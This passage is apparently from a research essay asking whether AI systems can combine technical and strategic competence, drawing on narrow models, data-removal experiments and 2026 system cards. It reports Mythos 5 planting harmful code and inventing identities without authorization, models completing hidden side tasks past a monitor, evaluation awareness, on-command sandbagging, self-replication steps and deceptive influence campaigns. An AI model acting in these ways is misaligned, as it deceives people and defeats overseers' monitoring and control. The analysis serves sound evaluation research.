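Genome models such as Evo 2 learn from DNA sequences in a similar way. Neither kind of model can read an instruction, write a program or decide which experiment to run next.

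Coding models such as StarCoder, which was trained mostly on software repositories, come closer to general technical competence. But repositories include comments, descriptions of changes and arguments about bugs, so they also contain a fair amount about what people want and how they work together.

The best-known strategic example is Cicero, which Meta presented in *Science* in 2022. Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously. No agreement is binding, so a player has to judge whom to trust. Cicero used the board and the other players' messages to predict what they would do, chose its own moves, and then wrote messages that fitted its plan. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents.

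Cicero could not write software or answer a question about chemistry. Its strategic competence was also narrow, since it planned only within the game, which required no knowledge of real governments or of its own situation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) found that Cicero won mainly through good tactics and had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Its language model had also learned from internet text before it learned from Diplomacy games, so Cicero was not trained only on its domain.

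Protein models have technical competence without strategic competence, and Cicero has the reverse, but both are too specialised to settle whether an AI can have broad competence of one kind without the other. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) suggests training some networks on language and others only on non-linguistic data, then giving them equivalent versions of the same tasks. If the networks without language matched the others across many technical tasks, an AI with broad engineering skills but little knowledge of people would look much more feasible.

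### From narrow topics to a broad competence

The removal experiments succeeded with narrow subjects. Medicine and nuclear physics have their own journals and vocabulary, so filters can find most of the relevant text. In the main experiment by Roland and colleagues, each removable field had only about 0.25% as much text as the general part of the corpus. Knowledge of people is spread across novels, news reports, court judgments and complaints about software, so a word list broad enough to find all of it would match most text.

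A smaller experiment by Roland and colleagues illustrates the problem. They trained models on children's stories sorted into 48 topics, leaving out some topics, such as stories about a deadline or time limit. A model trained without the deadline stories predicted them as well as a model trained on all the topics did 65% of the way through its training, because it had learned most of what it needed from other stories. Motives and promises appear in stories on every topic, so filtering by topic would probably remove even less of what a model learns about them.

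Filters would also miss a lot of relevant text. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, filtered models predicted text in the removed fields as well as the ordinary model did after 85% of its training. Models with the removable modules did only as well as the ordinary model after 60% of its training, so confining knowledge may work better than filtering when a subject is hard to label. Models can learn even from stray fragments, and Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

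A stricter filter would remove so much text that the model might become worse at engineering simply because it had learned less language. Researchers could check for this by training a third model with an equal amount of randomly chosen text removed. If only the model without text about people became worse at engineering, technical competence would seem to depend on knowledge about people. Roland and colleagues accept that when two capabilities overlap substantially, no method may separate them cleanly.

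The objection is weaker against the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, because mathematics is a broad subject and removing it left programming almost intact. But mathematics and code are also easy to recognise, and both are technical. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a model can lack much technical knowledge and keep its other abilities. The evidence that a model can have technical competence without strategic competence still comes from narrow systems.

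Even a successful reverse experiment might remove less competence than it seemed to. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could reason about the missing biology once a prompt supplied it. Similarly, a model that reasoned well but had learned nothing about parliaments might plan quite well after reading a few pages on how one works. Researchers would need to test such a model before and after briefing it on the people and institutions involved, to find out whether it lacked only information or also the skill to use it.

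## Checking which released systems combine the two

A developer might be able to train a model that is strong at engineering but knows little about people, but the practical question is whether companies release such systems. To find out, an evaluator sets a level for each competence, then checks systems one at a time, looking for a test result on each competence and recording which results are missing.

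The outcome for each competence is then "reached", "not reached" or "unknown". A system that clearly fails to reach one level does not combine the two, even when the other result is unknown. If a system reaches one level and nobody has tested the other, we don't know whether it combines them. Counting a missing test as a failure would make many systems look more lopsided than they are.

### Setting the levels

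Developers' own risk thresholds are convenient levels to use because the companies write them down and report results against them, but the definitions differ. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. The top tier in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 requires both full autonomy and new attack methods, so a model could reach one company's top level but not the other's.

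Mythos 5.1 came out in September 2026, and its system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's tests) covers both competences:

| Area | Lower level | Higher level | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Gives meaningful help with known attack techniques | Runs whole operations alone, using new attack methods | Lower level only |
| Chemistry and biology | Helps someone with basic technical training make a known weapon | Does the work of rare experts, which limits the development of new weapons | Lower level only |
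| Influence campaigns | Automates more than half of the infrastructure steps | Runs deceptive campaigns from start to finish with under 10% human oversight, builds relationships and exploits trust | Higher level inconclusive |

### A leading general-purpose model

Anthropic offers the same model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks many requests about hacking and biology. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted users get direct access to it.

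Mythos 5.1 clearly has technical skill. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos 5.1 gained full control of the program in 222 of 410 attempts (54%). It still fell short of the higher hacking level because Anthropic had not seen it develop new methods of attack.

In the influence test, a version of the model with reduced safety training had to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media, either to depress turnout for a candidate or to inflame divisions within a country, while the platforms banned its accounts and limited its posts. The median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range Anthropic associates with its higher level.

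Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive, for two reasons. The scores were close to the maximum, so the test could not distinguish a good campaigner from an excellent one. Claude models also played the targets, and AI audiences can be a poor guide to how people react. Only tests with people can measure whether a person comes to trust the model or still holds a changed belief weeks later. The released version refused both tasks.

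Mythos 5.1 therefore has both competences at the lower levels but not at the higher ones, where its hacking and biology results fall short. However, the lower level for influence mostly counts work such as setting up accounts, which takes more organisation than understanding of people. The most informative test would combine the lower technical levels with the higher influence level, but it is not yet known whether Mythos 5.1 meets that combination.

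Strategic and technical competence did not always improve together in earlier Claude models. In one of Anthropic's hacking tests, a model must find a flaw in open-source software from the OSS-Fuzz collection without hints and develop an attack from it. The table compares the number of top scores on that test with the influence scores.

| Model | Top scores on the hacking test | Turnout campaign (out of 32) | Division campaign (out of 32) |
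|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 17 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Mythos 5 | 13 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 4 | 23.5 | 26.0 |

Mythos 5 earned three times as many top scores as Opus 5 on the hacking test but was no better overall at running campaigns. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, describes a similar mismatch: Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test reported but was slightly weaker on influence campaigns. All these models are quite strong at both, so the differences fit a loose link between the two competences better than a real separation.

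METR, an outside evaluator, found that Mythos 5.1 was uneven in a different way. It was especially strong on tasks with clear measures of success and plenty of feedback, but still below expert level on tasks requiring the most judgement. This is roughly what Knight Lee's argument about engineers and strategists would lead us to expect. But METR tested judgement in AI research, which has more to do with choosing good experiments than with anticipating people.

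Evidence of situational awareness is stronger for the next version, Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during simulated situations designed to reveal bad behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to figures quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

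Those percentages don't measure how well the model can tell tests from ordinary work, because every transcript came from a test. A model that suspected a test everywhere would also score high. cheema adds that the system card gives little indication of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Mythos 5.2 also made modest progress in biology. In one exercise, people used it to plan work with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of 16 participants thought that without it they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But according to system card passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were.

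Outside testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mainly covers technical competence. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, average success on a set of hacking scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. On real software and hardware with no planted flaws, the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws but failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges. On strategic competence, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", which is when a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. This section is relevant to situational awareness but doesn't show whether the model can persuade or outmanoeuvre anyone.

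During a cyber test in 2026, Mythos 5 tried to plant harmful code in a real software project and invented identities to win over its developers, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the same test. The attempt at deception does not prove that the model is skilled at it.

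### Leading open-weight models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, compared the hacking ability of closed models with that of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

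A gap measured in months doesn't show what level of capability a model has reached. To use this result to check whether a model has both kinds of competence, an evaluator would have to find out which threshold the older closed models had reached, then assume that a model that matches them on AISI's tests would also match them on the developer's tests. That assumption is reasonable for hacking, where success is easy to verify.

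The comparison doesn't measure strategic competence, so the check remains incomplete. DeepSeek-R1, an earlier model from V4-Pro's developer, came third of nine in Shanghai AI Lab's persuasion test with human participants, and V4-Pro is probably not much worse. Still, the uneven progress of the Claude models is a reason not to infer a missing social score from a technical one.

Outside researchers could run the missing tests on open models without the developer's permission. The results would matter more than usual because an open model's ordinary good behaviour is little protection against someone who wants to use a dangerous ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* observes that basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals.

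### A security specialist built on a general model

Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.1, a general-purpose model, according to the model's system card. The product looks specialized because Anthropic sells it to businesses as a tool that scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs, which a person then reviews. Anthropic had tested the underlying model for influence campaigns, hidden actions and awareness of being tested.

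One of those tests, LinuxArena, measures how often a model can carry out a hidden side task without a monitoring model detecting it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without extended thinking and 13.9% with it. Success takes technical skill and some ability to anticipate what the monitor will flag, so the score mixes the two competences. The monitor is another Claude model, which may be easier or harder to fool than a person.

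These results are for the model itself, not for Claude Security as customers use it. A tool that reads code and proposes repairs gives the model much less opportunity to manipulate anyone than a chatbot does, and human review limits what the model can do by itself. Further training changed the weights of the specialist models discussed earlier and sometimes damaged their general abilities. Here, only the deployment is narrow, so a company can present a broad model as a narrow product without losing any of the model's general abilities.

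The most useful thing to find out about a commercial specialist system is therefore which model it is built on. If the seller won't disclose this, an evaluator should treat the system's strategic competence as unknown. A product description that mentions only code or biology is not evidence that the model lacks other abilities.

### How quickly the levels rose

AISI has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, most of them general-purpose language models. Its report came out on 18 December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), and covers models released up to October of that year. Results rose in every technical area:

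| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above (2025) |
| Hacking tasks for someone with under a year's experience | Under 9% solved (late 2023) | 50% solved (2025) |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% solved (late 2023) | Over 40% solved (mid-2025) |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% success (summer 2025) |

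The biology figures are relative to the experts' score of 38%, so "60% above" means a score of about 61%. In the laboratory, non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people with only the internet.

The 2025 report's hacking figures are already out of date. In that report, models rarely got past the early stages of a realistic attack on a network. By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. AISI also reported that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every few months, compared with roughly every eight months before.

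This is good evidence that several technical abilities rose over the same period. It is weaker evidence that single systems had all of them, because the charts show the best result so far in each area, and different models may have held the records. A common upward trend also doesn't show that the abilities depend on each other, for the reasons that led Zhu and others to adjust their correlations for release date.

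The report covers strategic competence mostly in passing, when it mentions growing persuasive ability. Its self-replication tasks come closest to combining strategic and technical competence, since some involve dealing with institutions, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud company. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at the more technical tasks of installing copies of themselves and keeping access. Dealing with institutions was evidently not the main obstacle, at least in simplified versions of the tasks.

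The report found that models could deliberately underperform on tests when told to, but AISI had not caught one doing so unprompted.

### Counting general and specialised systems

How common it is for AI models to combine strategic and technical competence depends on whether one counts models, training computation or use, because general models are few, large and heavily used. Suppose a market has 20 general models and 80 narrow ones, each general model took 100 times as much computation to train as each narrow one, and people use a general model nine times out of ten. General models are then 20% of the models, but they account for 90% of use and 96% of training computation (2,000 of 2,080 units).

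If all the general models have both competences and none of the narrow ones do, having both is the exception by the first count and the default by the other two. These numbers are invented, but the direction is realistic. Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model had 3 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, and training computation grows with model size and the amount of data.

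Counting products gives yet another result. Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Security are three offerings that share one model. One of them is a specialist, so a third would count as narrow in a survey of products, but a survey of models would find no narrow ones.

Lists of notable models, such as Epoch AI's database, usually sort entries by domain, for example language, vision, biology or games. A model's domain doesn't directly show whether it has both strategic and technical competence. A translation program and a general chatbot both belong under language, though only the chatbot might plan around what people will do. Someone counting general systems would have to look at what each model can do and decide whether to include old models that few people still use.

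The best way to count systems depends on the risk. Weighting them by use is natural for accidents that could happen in any conversation. If a catastrophe would require extraordinary ability, weighting by training computation is probably better, because it gives the most weight to the strongest systems. A simple count of models is a better measure of what researchers find worth building than of risk.

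### Why companies build general models

The main reason is that a company pays for pretraining once and can then sell the result in many markets. Suppose a general model costs $500 million to train and $5 million to adapt to each field, while a separate narrow model costs $40 million per field. With these made-up figures, the general model is cheaper if the company serves at least fifteen fields ($575 million against $600 million for fifteen).

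Buyers also tend to need both competences for their work. A security tool, for example, is more useful if it can explain a flaw to the team that must fix it. Few customers would pay extra for a model that knew less about people. Burnham's "contingent" explanation of correlated scores relies on this kind of demand.

Safeguards let a company sell a general model with some abilities blocked. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that everyone can use as Fable and that organisations doing beneficial work in security or biomedicine can apply to use as Mythos. This is simpler than training a separate model for each group of users. However, the filters also stop some harmless requests, and the model still has the blocked abilities if someone gets around the filters.

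Narrow models have advantages when a task is repetitive. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A company that sorts a million emails a day, with 500 tokens in each email and 5 in each answer, would pay $4,200 a day, or about $1.5 million a year. A small model that did the job at a hundredth of the price would cost about $15,000 a year. It might also answer faster and run on the company's own computers, which would keep private data inside the company.

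Some data also has little to do with language. Protein models, for example, learn from sequences that general models are less suited to handle. A hospital or regulator may find it easier to validate a system that does one thing.

General models may make narrow ones easier to build. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, with only broad instructions from people, trained a model that was 100 times smaller than one recently published in *Science* and outperformed it. If this becomes routine, the number of narrow models could grow quickly while general models continue to do the planning.

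General-purpose models can also use specialised tools. In AISI's tests of plasmid design (planning small rings of DNA for genetic engineering), models used web search and biology software, though they still had trouble completing a whole design. A general-purpose model with access to a strong protein model could combine its own knowledge of people with technical skill that would not be apparent from its training or its own test scores. A check for both kinds of competence should therefore cover the tools a system can use as well as the model itself.
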